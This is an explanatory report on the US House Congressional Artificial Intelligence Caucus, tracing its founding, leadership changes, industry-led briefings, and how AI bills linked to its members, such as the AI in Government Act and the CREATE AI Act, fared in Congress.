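# The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus: its influence on US AI policy and the limits of that influence

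## What the caucus is and how it has tried to educate Congress

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus is a voluntary, bipartisan group of US House members interested in artificial intelligence (AI). John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched it in May 2017 to teach fellow lawmakers about the technology, mainly by bringing in outside experts. As of December 2026, its leaders are the Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Doris Matsui of California and the Republicans Michael McCaul of Texas and Jay Obernolte of California. A Senate caucus from 2019 and the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus from 2026 are separate groups with similar names.

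Several people who led the caucus also wrote AI bills, and some of those proposals are now federal law. The caucus doesn't necessarily deserve credit for those laws, because a caucus has no vote and its leaders hold other positions that carry power, especially on committees. To judge how much the caucus itself has mattered, we first need to know what a caucus can do.

### What a House caucus can and cannot do

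Starting a House caucus takes little more than a letter giving the group's name, purpose, officers and staff contact, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*. Members must register the group again in every Congress, the two-year term between House elections. The House has had caucuses on candy, cement, bourbon and algae, and the number of registered caucuses rose from 105 in 2001–2002 to 408 in 2021–2022.

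A caucus has few resources of its own. *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (Eckman, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, states that a caucus has no legal identity or employees. It cannot have office space or a separate website, use official funds for stationery, or accept money, goods or services from private donors. Members can have their own aides work for it. However, eleven caucuses in 2021–2022 had a special status that let members pool staff and salaries, which requires shared employees from at least 30 offices. The House registers list aides in the co-chairs' own offices as the AI caucus's contacts.

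None of this gives a caucus any control over a bill. When a member introduces one, the Speaker refers it to the standing committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject. If a committee decides to act, it holds a markup, a meeting at which its members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. House leaders then decide whether to bring the bill to the floor. If it passes, it goes to the Senate, which has its own committees and crowded calendar. A single senator can block quick passage there, and overcoming a determined objection normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers have to pass identical text before the president can sign it. A bill that has not completed this process by the end of the two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsor has to start again.

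Most bills never leave committee, often because no one makes time for them. This makes must-pass bills attractive to sponsors. Examples include the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy every year, and the annual laws that fund the government. A short AI proposal that would never get its own day of Senate debate can pass as one section of a defense bill of a thousand pages or more. But the sponsor gives up some control, because party leaders and the heads of the committees that negotiate the bill decide whether to include the section and can rewrite it.

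AI policy often becomes law this way, as part of larger bills. The Senate AI Caucus says on its page *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* that 15 of its bills have become law since 2019. All five acts it names there were passed as parts of two larger ones, the NDAA for fiscal 2021 and the spending act that Congress passed at the end of 2020.

The benefits of a caucus that Eckman lists include holding briefings, drawing attention to a subject, and giving members a place to work on issues that fall under several committees, as AI does. The same report cites critics who say that caucuses have become too numerous to mean much, that they compete with the committees, and that they can give special interests undue attention.

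### Founding and leadership

According to the Office of Congressman John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, Delaney and Olson's caucus would inform policymakers about AI's "technological, economic and social impacts" and ensure that rapid innovation "benefits Americans as fully as possible." The caucus's website still carries that mission statement almost word for word. The second goal is not neutral, because it starts from rapid innovation as a given and is about how to spread the gains. Olson's motto for the caucus's method was "Educate then Legislate", which he repeated when Delaney, his co-chair, left, in the Office of Congressman Pete Olson's *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*.

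The other five members at the launch were Jared Polis, Derek Kilmer, Anna Eshoo, André Carson and Debbie Dingell. All five were Democrats, so Olson was the only Republican.

Delaney's office also claimed that he had first founded the caucus in 2015. The Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2016), a register dated May 9, 2016, lists a Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus with Delaney as its only chair. The group therefore existed before 2017, and only its bipartisan version began in May of that year. The register does not show when the caucus first registered, so the 2015 date relies on his office's claim.

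Since then the leadership has changed with every new Congress. The evidence for most terms comes from the same committee's later registers, *115th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2018), *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2023) and *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), and from an archived December 2020 list, *Congressional Member Organizations*. These are snapshots, so they show who led the caucus in a given Congress but not the day anyone took over.

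The record of the caucus is weakest for the 2021–2022 Congress. An undated statement from the Congressional AI Caucus lists Jerry McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez as co-chairs, but the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations*, as archived in September 2022, has no AI caucus under either "Artificial" or "Congressional". The registration may have lapsed, or someone may have left the caucus off the list. Either way, McNerney and Gonzalez were acting as co-chairs at some point in that Congress.

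| Congress | Co-chairs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–2016) | John Delaney (D), alone | Committee on House Administration, May 9, 2016 |
| 115th (2017–2018) | John Delaney (D), Pete Olson (R) | Committee on House Administration, February 5, 2018 |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Jerry McNerney (D), Pete Olson (R) | Committee on House Administration, archived December 9, 2020 |
| 117th (2021–2022) | Jerry McNerney (D), Anthony Gonzalez (R) | Congressional AI Caucus, undated |
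| 118th (2023–2024) | Anna Eshoo (D), Michael McCaul (R) | Committee on House Administration, March 2, 2023 |
| 119th (2025–2026) | Don Beyer (D), Doris Matsui (D), Michael McCaul (R), Jay Obernolte (R) | Committee on House Administration, February 2, 2026 |

The caucus tends to promote its vice chairs. Eshoo and McCaul joined the leadership as vice chairs under McNerney and Gonzalez. Beyer was a vice chair in early 2024, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force*, and Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* gave Obernolte the same title. These ranks matter for deciding who deserves credit. Any work Eshoo did on AI before 2021 was as an ordinary member of the caucus. When Obernolte became chair of the House AI Task Force in February 2024 (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2024), his authority came from House leaders.

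### Briefings, and how many people came

The first event the new caucus advertised was a congressional briefing on June 28, 2017, hosted by IBM. In those early months Delaney also met reporters with David Kenny, who ran IBM's AI product, Watson, and Dean Garfield, who led the Information Technology Industry Council. The council represents Google, Facebook, Apple and other technology companies in Washington. Delaney told the reporters that the caucus would educate members first and that it was too early to consider much legislation, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*. Garfield offered his association's help in educating members.

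FedScoop reported in *AI Caucus could help generate support for much-needed legislation* that by 2020 the caucus, under McNerney and Olson, had held at least four meetings with industry on subjects such as bias and the security of personal information. The caucus was also working with congressional committees and the National Institute of Standards and Technology on a common vocabulary for AI. McNerney hoped this work would make it easier to pass bills, including one of his own.

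In 2021–2022 the caucus planned a broader project, AI Across America, as a series of forums with SeedAI, a nonprofit policy organization, and experts from different regions and backgrounds. The aim was to find ways to bring AI training and research to communities across the country. The co-chairs said they would announce "lines of effort" after an exploratory period, but they did not set a number of forums or a target.

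Much of the remaining public record shows co-chairs speaking at other organizations' events. Olson and Delaney appeared at an Axios discussion near the end of Delaney's term. ASME's *Task Force on American Innovation Webinar on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes an online briefing at which McNerney explained the caucus's goals for a coalition that supports federal research funding. Such appearances publicize the caucus, but they don't necessarily give members of Congress a chance to learn from experts.

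The only attendance figure is an estimate from McNerney, who had good reason to promote the caucus. At a technology forum in about 2019, he said that caucus meetings generally draw few people, but that the AI caucus averaged around 15 members of Congress, with staff "packed shoulder to shoulder", even on days when members fly home. *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, from GovCIO Media & Research, attributes the interest partly to worry about jobs. If the figure is right, about one in thirty House members attended, which is a respectable turnout for a voluntary meeting. The staff turnout may matter more, since aides do much of the drafting.

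There is no evidence on whether anyone learned anything. There seems to be no public attendance log, survey of members, or study comparing those who attended with those who didn't. Congress has collected this kind of evidence before. The Democratic Study Group, a caucus that moderate and liberal House Democrats formed in 1959, had paid staff who wrote briefing papers on upcoming votes. Eckman recounts a 1977 House commission survey in which 37 percent of members and 66 percent of legislative assistants said they relied heavily on the group's material for information about bills headed to the floor.

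The AI caucus could hardly have copied that model, because in 1995 the House abolished the kind of caucus that could draw on institutional resources in that way. The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's in-house source of scientific advice, closed the same year, and a caucus with borrowed aides is a weak substitute for it. McNerney said at a 2020 event that reviving the office alone would not be enough and that Congress needed a group of technical experts to advise it.

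### Learning from industry

With no money for research, the caucus depended on experts who would come for free, and many of those worked for companies with a stake in AI policy. In a column for The Washington Times (2018), Cheryl Chumley argued that members of the caucus were well placed to push policy that would enrich them, and she listed their campaign donations:

- Polis had received $73,250 since 2007 from the Foundry Group, a venture capital firm with investments in AI startups.
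- Kilmer had received $19,200 from Microsoft and $10,500 from Boeing in the 2017–2018 election cycle.
- Dingell had received $15,200 from Boeing in the same cycle.
- Delaney had received $70,600 from the bank JPMorgan Chase since 2011.

I would not build much on these numbers.

Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so totals like these combine money from a company's political action committee with money from its employees. Microsoft and Boeing are also big employers in Kilmer's home state of Washington and had reasons unrelated to AI to support him. Polis received only $10,800 of his Foundry Group money in 2017–2018. Chumley questioned one proposal, Delaney's 2017 bill for a federal advisory committee on AI (the FUTURE of AI Act), but she identified nothing the caucus had done for a donor.

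The technology industry's access to lawmakers is a better-founded concern than its money. At Delaney's session with reporters, he, an IBM executive and the head of a technology lobby all dismissed the idea that AI would cause widespread job losses. For the opposing view, The Hill had to cite warnings from outside the session by two other technology executives, Elon Musk of Tesla and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Lawmakers who listened only to the first group would have heard one side of an unresolved dispute.

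The founders had good reason to bring in knowledge from outside Congress. In an NPR interview, *Lawmakers* (2017), Delaney said that people in business, universities and nonprofits were "obsessed" with how innovation was changing society, while Congress spent very little time on it. He also wanted the Treasury and the Departments of Defense and Labor to report on how AI would affect their fields over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, which would have given Congress a source of advice outside the industry. He thought Congress might need to consider a law if companies did too little to make their algorithms transparent.

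The founders had, however, already reached some conclusions, and part of what the caucus set out to teach was that the worst fears about AI were misplaced. Musk had called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" that July. Olson told NPR that an AI takeover "won't happen", and Delaney expected people to have a thousand opportunities to step in before anything like that could.

### A test of influence

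The caucus cannot pass legislation, so its influence on the law can be seen only in what particular people did with particular proposals. Four questions help separate the caucus's influence from everyone else's.

- Did the sponsor lead the caucus at the time? Members often work on AI before they become co-chairs, or through a committee seat that would have given them the same opening anyway.
- Did the bill pass by itself? House passage alone is a real achievement, but it changes no law.
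- Did its text become law, or only its idea? Similar language in a later act is much stronger evidence than a similar goal.
- Who put it there? A Senate sponsor, a committee chair or a party leader may have done the work.

The AI in Government Act, which set rules for federal agencies' use of AI, illustrates the last problem. FedScoop called it McNerney's bill in 2020, but senators had introduced versions in 2018 and 2019. The Senate AI Caucus also counts it among its accomplishments.

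## 2017 to 2020: the first bills and the larger laws that carried them

Between 2017 and 2020, people connected with the caucus sponsored three notable AI proposals, none of which became law as a standalone bill. One passed as part of the December 2020 government funding act and another as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2021. Parts of the third also seem to have ended up in that NDAA. The NDAA also contained a much larger measure, the National AI Initiative Act, but most of the credit for it belongs to people outside the caucus.

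### The FUTURE of AI Act

The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, H.R. 4625, came closer than any other bill of this period to being the caucus's own. Delaney and Olson introduced it on December 12, 2017, about seven months after they launched the caucus, and Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey sponsored the Senate version. In the announcement from Cantwell's office, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), Delaney said that he and Olson were "shining a spotlight on these issues" as co-chairs of the caucus, and Olson thanked Delaney as his co-chair.

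The *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017) would have had the Secretary of Commerce appoint an advisory committee, but it would not have regulated anyone. The committee would have had 19 voting members: five from universities and research, six from industry, six from civil society and two from organized labor. They would have had 540 days to report on jobs, bias, privacy, investment, the government's own use of AI and several other subjects, and the secretary would then have had 90 days to send Congress recommendations. The Commerce Department would have paid for the committee from its existing budget, and private donors could have covered up to half of the committee's spending, an odd arrangement for a body meant to give independent advice about an industry.

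The bill also called for advice on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a "notional future" system that seems at least as intelligent as a person across a wide range of behavior. But its list of study topics did not include the possibility of people losing control of such a system. This omission was consistent with Delaney and Olson's public statements at the time.

Because the agenda was so broad, the Speaker referred the bill to six committees: Energy and Commerce, Science, Education and the Workforce, Foreign Affairs, Judiciary, and Oversight. Two of them referred it to subcommittees. The second of those referrals, on May 22, 2018, is the last action listed in ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), which records no votes. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

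The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the aim of building expertise before regulating but doubted that this committee could do it. R Street Institute's *Washington's growing AI anxiety* made two main criticisms:

- The bill wrote a definition of AI into law too early, and later policy might inherit it.
- It gave 19 people, only five of them academics, a year and a half to study more than a dozen difficult subjects.

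R Street preferred several specialized committees in different agencies, or a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment.

The worry about definitions was justified. Congress put a very similar definition into section 238(g) of the NDAA for fiscal 2019 and later reused it in the AI in Government Act. But the National AI Initiative Act, enacted within a week of the AI in Government Act, defines AI differently.

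### From the FUTURE bill to the National AI Advisory Committee

The sponsors tried again in 2020. Cantwell's new version, S. 3771, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on July 22, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020). Olson and McNerney, by then the caucus's co-chairs, introduced H.R. 7559 on July 9. It died in the House Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020).

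Six months later Congress created something similar when Section 5104 of the 2021 NDAA required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a National AI Advisory Committee. Most of that section comes from the House Science Committee's own bill, H.R. 6216. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), already included an advisory committee with nine duties, under the Secretary of Energy. The enacted version, in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), keeps those nine duties and adds four, all of which closely match passages in Delaney's 2017 bill.

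| Subject | 2017 bill | Law of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "the possible effect of technological displacement" | "the possible consequences of technological displacement" |
| Government operations | "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery" | The same four areas in the same order |
| Legal responsibility | "violations of laws by an artificial intelligence system" | "violations of existing laws by an artificial intelligence system" |
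| Rural areas | How AI "can serve or enhance opportunities in rural communities" | How AI "can enhance opportunities" for "urban, Tribal, and rural communities" |

Nobody seems to have said in a public document that the FUTURE bill was the source, but there is too much shared wording for this to be a coincidence. The negotiators very probably worked from some version of the bill.

The most likely source is Cantwell's 2020 bill, which put the committee under Commerce, as the law does. Olson and McNerney's bill would have assigned it to the National Science Foundation. Cantwell's bill also covered AI in law enforcement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee* (2020), and section 5104 of the law requires a subcommittee on that subject. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on a Senate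 committee that helped negotiate the final text. The caucus's founders can fairly claim credit for some of the wording, but probably not for getting it into law.

Unlike the committee proposed in 2017, the enacted one is a standing body that must report at least every three years, so it has more time for its long agenda. But the law does not set the number of members or each group's share of the seats, and organized labor lost its guaranteed places. The Commerce Department later established the committee and called for nominations to it and to the law enforcement subcommittee.

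### The AI in Government Act

McNerney's strongest claim to credit for a law is the AI in Government Act, H.R. 2575. He introduced it on May 8, 2019, with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, and the Speaker referred it only to the Oversight and Reform Committee. Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Senate version, S. 1363, the same day with Kamala Harris and his partners on the 2018 bill, Rob Portman and Cory Gardner.

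The House passed H.R. 2575 by voice vote on September 14, 2020, under a procedure for uncontroversial bills that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody spoke against it. McNerney said that "as co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus" he had heard how agencies were using AI or planning to use it, and he named seven, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Labor. The remark, in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), is the clearest sign from these years that a co-chair used what he learned through the caucus to argue for a bill. He also thanked the Oversight Committee's staff and the Senate sponsors.

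The Senate did not take up the bill as a standalone measure. Both co-chairs were still promoting it on October 23, 2020, when Smith (2020) reported for MeriTalk that it was waiting on the Senate's calendar. In December, congressional negotiators put it into the government funding deal, which became law on the 27th. In *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use*, Senator Brian Schatz's office presents the bill's enactment as the senators' achievement and does not mention McNerney.

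The law's text suggests that the House played a larger role than that. The law, which AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) reproduces, is almost word for word the bill by McNerney, a caucus co-chair, that the House passed in September. The version that the Senate committee approved would, for example, have kept a new AI center going for ten years instead of five and required yearly briefings to Congress. Only the last step, getting the bill into the funding act, may have depended mostly on senators.

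The law gave four sets of instructions:

- The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had to run an AI Center of Excellence to advise other agencies.
- The White House Office of Management and Budget had 270 days to tell agencies how to buy and use AI, including how to find and reduce discriminatory bias.
- Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan for following that guidance, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.
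- The Office of Personnel Management had 18 months to identify the skills that AI jobs need, create or update a job category for them, and forecast hiring.

Agencies face no penalty for ignoring these requirements, and implementation was slow. The budget office's guidance was due in September 2021 but came out two and a half years late, in March 2024, as memorandum M-24-10. By then, President Biden had separately ordered such guidance in an October 2023 executive order. Because the guidance was late, the agencies' plans were not due until September 2024.

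The center, by contrast, existed before the law did. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), the General Services Administration created it "in response to this legislation" in October 2019, before either chamber had voted. The committee was promoting the bill, and it also says the center was acting on the findings of a White House summit that September, so the legislation was probably only part of the reason. The center was small, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate version would cost about $2 million a year and require four or five new employees. The section authorizing the center was set to expire on December 27, 2025.

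### How the NAIRR Task Force Act got into the defense bill

University researchers often can't afford the computing power that large AI experiments need. The proposed National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would give them shared access to computers and data. The bill to plan it did not pass on its own, but its proposal became law within seven months as part of a larger bill.

1. In March 2020 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had created in an earlier NDAA, recommended a resource of this kind.
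2. On June 4, Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced H.R. 7096, which would set up a task force to plan it. They cited the commission's advice, as Inside Tech Media (2020) reported. Portman and Senator Martin Heinrich introduced a Senate version.
3. The Speaker referred the House bill to the Science Committee, which never acted on it. LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) lists its introduction and referral, both on June 4, and nothing after.
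4. On July 1 the House Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the NDAA with the proposal inside, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA to Establish National Cloud*. The full House passed the defense bill on July 21.
5. Negotiators from the two chambers then wrote a common text and kept the task force in it. The House approved that text on December 8 by 335 to 78 and the Senate on December 11 by 84 to 13, as CSET's *Legislative Roundup* records.
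6. President Trump vetoed the NDAA for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto on December 28 and the Senate on January 1, 2021, and the task force became law as section 5106.

Step 4 mattered most, and it depended on who sat on the Armed Services Committee. Eshoo and Gonzalez did not, but the list of amendments in U.S. House of Representatives (2020) shows that four of the bill's nine sponsors were members and offered amendments that day: Sherrill, Ro Khanna, Anthony Brindisi and Seth Moulton. Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik each offered a package of the national security commission's recommendations. One of those packages may well have included the task force, since the idea came from the commission, but the list's descriptions are too brief to confirm this.

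The bill's 21 backers outside Congress included Stanford and other universities, as well as Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Several of these companies rent out computing power, and Nvidia makes the chips. A federal program to buy researchers more of both would bring them business, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

Section 5106 created only a 12-member task force, with four members each from government, universities and private organizations, to study whether the resource was feasible and to write a plan for it. The National Science Foundation and the White House science office announced the members in June 2021, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2021), after the law's May 1 deadline for appointing them. The task force delivered its report, and the foundation began a pilot. The House Science Committee's *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise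 of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024), the charter for a February 2024 hearing, lists both on the agenda. A permanent resource needed another bill, the CREATE AI Act.

Eshoo and Gonzalez became co-chairs of the caucus only later, so the task force can't be credited to the caucus's leadership. McNerney was the only one of the two co-chairs in 2020 who signed on to H.R. 7096, as one of six additional sponsors. The order of events suggests instead that legislating on AI may have helped members rise in the caucus.

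### Who deserves credit for the National AI Initiative Act

The task force and the advisory committee were small parts of the National AI Initiative Act, which makes up a whole division of the 2021 NDAA. The act set up a White House office and an interagency committee to coordinate federal AI research, required a strategic plan within two years, and authorized a network of research institutes. It expires after ten years.

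Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021) called the NDAA's AI provisions the most substantial federal AI legislation up to that point. *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described the act as the closest thing to a national AI strategy that Congress had formally endorsed. Both judgments seem right, though Congress had passed little on AI before. The act mainly coordinates, studies and supports research. It does not require AI companies to test their systems or report accidents, and the institutes it authorizes still depend on Congress for funding each year.

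Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, on March 12, 2020. The bill went only to their committee. On July 1, Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered a version of it in the House Armed Services Committee as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act.

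It could still have failed, because the Senate's defense bill had no equivalent that summer. The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, warned in its *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020) that a fight over renaming military bases could stall the whole NDAA. The final text then needed agreement from nearly 20 committees, by CNAS's count, and few people other than committee leaders can arrange that.

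Much of the content of H.R. 6216 came from researchers. In 2018 and 2019, the Computing Community Consortium, an arm of the same association, brought together more than 100 researchers to write a 20-year plan for AI research, led by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Bart Selman of Cornell. The association said that this roadmap had "heavily influenced and informed" the bill, and it called the bill's inclusion in the House NDAA "a major win for the computing research community". The association had an interest in saying so, because its members stood to receive the grants. But the roadmap did come out in August 2019, seven months before the bill, and in March 2020 the association had also praised Johnson and Lucas for consulting researchers, industry and government.

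The caucus's co-chairs, McNerney and Olson, one from each party, were two of the bill's five original cosponsors. In ASME's *Letter in Support of National AI Research Initiative*, a coalition that included the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, thanked the cosponsors as a group for reaching out to people outside Congress. This included McNerney and Olson, but as cosponsors rather than as caucus leaders.

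Johnson and Lucas would very likely have written the same bill without the caucus, because they had the committee, the staff and the researchers' roadmap. The best argument for the caucus is that three years of briefings may have left members of those 20 or so committees better informed and readier to agree, which is plausible but unproven. When the House approved the final NDAA, Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate Commerce Committee, the Armed Services Committees, many other committees and dozens of outside advisers. Their statement, issued by the House Science Committee (2020), does not mention the caucus.

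## 2021 to 2024: generative AI and the move to a House task force

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, the task force that Congress had created through the 2021 NDAA gave lawmakers its plan for a National AI Research Resource. Anna Eshoo and Michael McCaul had just become co-chairs of the caucus, with Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte as vice chairs. They now had a detailed proposal to turn into a bill, at a time of wide public interest in AI.

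The clearest change after ChatGPT was in AI bills, which began to deal with the most advanced models. Reporters also started identifying bills' sponsors by their positions in the caucus. It is hard to say whether the caucus grew, because nobody seems to have published counts of its members or briefings from before and after ChatGPT.

### The CREATE AI Act

All four caucus leaders introduced the CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077, on July 28, 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Research Infrastructure Gains Bipartisan Congress Support*, 2023). It and the FUTURE of AI Act are the two bills that can best be described as the caucus's own. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, later credited the CREATE AI Act to Eshoo and "her bipartisan co-chairs on the House AI caucus" (transcript in Hendrix, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, 2024). The leaders of the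 Senate AI Caucus, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, led the Senate version.

The bill would make NAIRR a permanent program of the National Science Foundation, open to students as well as researchers. The foundation began a two-year pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump later repealed the order, but the pilot continued.

The original House bill authorized no money. On September 11, 2024, the House Science Committee adopted Lofgren's substitute, which authorized $430 million a year for six years, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). The total of $2.58 billion nearly matched the NAIRR task force's estimate of $2.6 billion, which FedScoop reported when the bill was introduced. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The committee approved the bill by voice vote. The Senate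 Commerce Committee had approved its own version, without the funding, in July, so the bill was ready for the floor in both chambers.

The bill had 67 House sponsors and little or no organized opposition. A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, asked House leaders to pass it before the end of the year, either alone or as part of a must-pass bill, but they did not do so.

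Part of the problem was that only 24 legislative days remained after the November election, by Axios's (2024) count. Axios also noted that Republicans, who were about to control the Senate and probably the House, had little reason to make deals with Democrats. The NDAA was the only likely vehicle. Negotiators considered adding the CREATE AI Act to it, but the act was not in the compromise text of December 7 (K&L Gates, *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA*, 2025).

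The year-end funding bill was the last chance to pass the CREATE AI Act. The bill's first draft contained several technology measures, including one against deepfake pornography, but Congress dropped many of them before passing a slimmer version on December 21, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech, Broadband Bills Dropped by Congress in New Funding Bill* (2025). Even a place in the draft might not have saved the act. It lapsed without a floor vote, and Eshoo, its lead sponsor, retired from Congress.

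There is no public account of who kept the bill out of the NDAA, or why. The bill's cost may have been a factor, because the sponsors removed that cost when they tried again.

### The second attempt, from 2025

Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. The new version authorizes no specific amount of funding but lets the program accept donations, such as cloud computing, datasets and AI models, from companies and federal agencies. The sponsors presented this as a way to avoid "a massive new federal expenditure" while the Trump administration was cutting agency budgets, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025).

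The Computing Research Association, whose members would use the resource, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that if Congress provided no money, the National Science Foundation would have to take it from other programs. It added that private donations were unlikely to fill the gap, and asked whether such a program was worth keeping without federal support. Private funding is also in tension with the bill's purpose. Obernolte has said he worries that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", yet those companies are the most likely donors.

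The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 35 sponsors, including three of the four current caucus leaders. McCaul, who co-sponsored the first version, is not listed. Senators Todd Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Cory Booker introduced a new Senate version in April 2026.

The June committee vote was still the House bill's latest action in early September, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. The CREATE AI Act is therefore not law as of December 2026, more than three years after the caucus's leaders first proposed it. The NDAA for fiscal 2027 is the obvious remaining bill to attach it to. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense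 Authorization*). If the CREATE AI Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will need to introduce it a third time.

### A bill to make AI companies disclose more

Beyer and Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 6881, on December 22, 2023. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that can do many different tasks; the one behind ChatGPT is an example. The bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nine months to write rules on what companies must tell the commission and the public about them. According to the text, US Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), the FTC would have had to consider requiring:

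- the sources of the training data, including personal data and whatever copyright owners would need to enforce their rights
- the size and makeup of that data, and how the company filtered and labeled it
- the model's intended uses, foreseeable risks and limitations, and past versions
- the company's efforts to follow federal guidance on managing AI risks
- test results, including the model's precautions when people ask about subjects such as biological or chemical synthesis, cybersecurity and elections
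- the computing power that the model needs for training and operation

The bill required the FTC to mandate some disclosures but only to "consider" the items on the list, so it did not guarantee any particular one.

The bill's scope also didn't match its findings. The findings are mostly about copyright lawsuits and inaccurate or biased answers, which are problems with almost any chatbot. But the bill's definition covers only models that are good at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. A company whose model caused many copyright problems could still have argued that the law didn't cover it.

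Companies that broke the FTC's rules would have faced penalties, but the rules would have required only disclosure. A developer could have reported that its model gave dangerous answers about making pathogens and then released it anyway. Supporters of transparency would reasonably argue that such a report gives customers, journalists and regulators something to act on, but the company would still have made the decision about safety.

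The Speaker referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action. Both sponsors were Democrats in a House with a Republican majority. A bipartisan version, H.R. 8094, followed in March 2026 with Beyer as its lead cosponsor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

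### A bill to put AI safety research into law

Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497. Both belonged to the caucus, but they also led the new House AI Task Force, and Frank Lucas, the Science Committee's chairman, described them as the task force's leaders when the committee took up the bill in September 2024.

The bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis and renamed it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Biden administration had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center would have tested AI systems, studied how to measure their safety, and helped develop voluntary standards. It would also have examined how AI could threaten the economy or national security.

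US Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) set unusually explicit limits on the center. It gave no agency new power to regulate, and the center could not make companies share data. If a company did share information with NIST for this work, no federal, state or local agency could use it to regulate that company. This last rule would encourage companies to be candid with the center's researchers, but if the researchers learned something alarming, other agencies could not act on it.

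Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, as did two groups that favor stronger government action on AI, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The companies had little to lose from a center that could not compel them to do anything. The Center for AI Policy called the nine AI bills before the committee that day useful and strongly endorsed this one and a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

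The only real dispute in committee was over funding. The bill authorized $10 million for a single year. Lofgren, a cosponsor, said this "significantly underfunds" the work and objected to dropping the institute's name. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending far more on their own institutes. Lucas answered that he did not want to "hand over a blank check", and Stevens withdrew her amendment.

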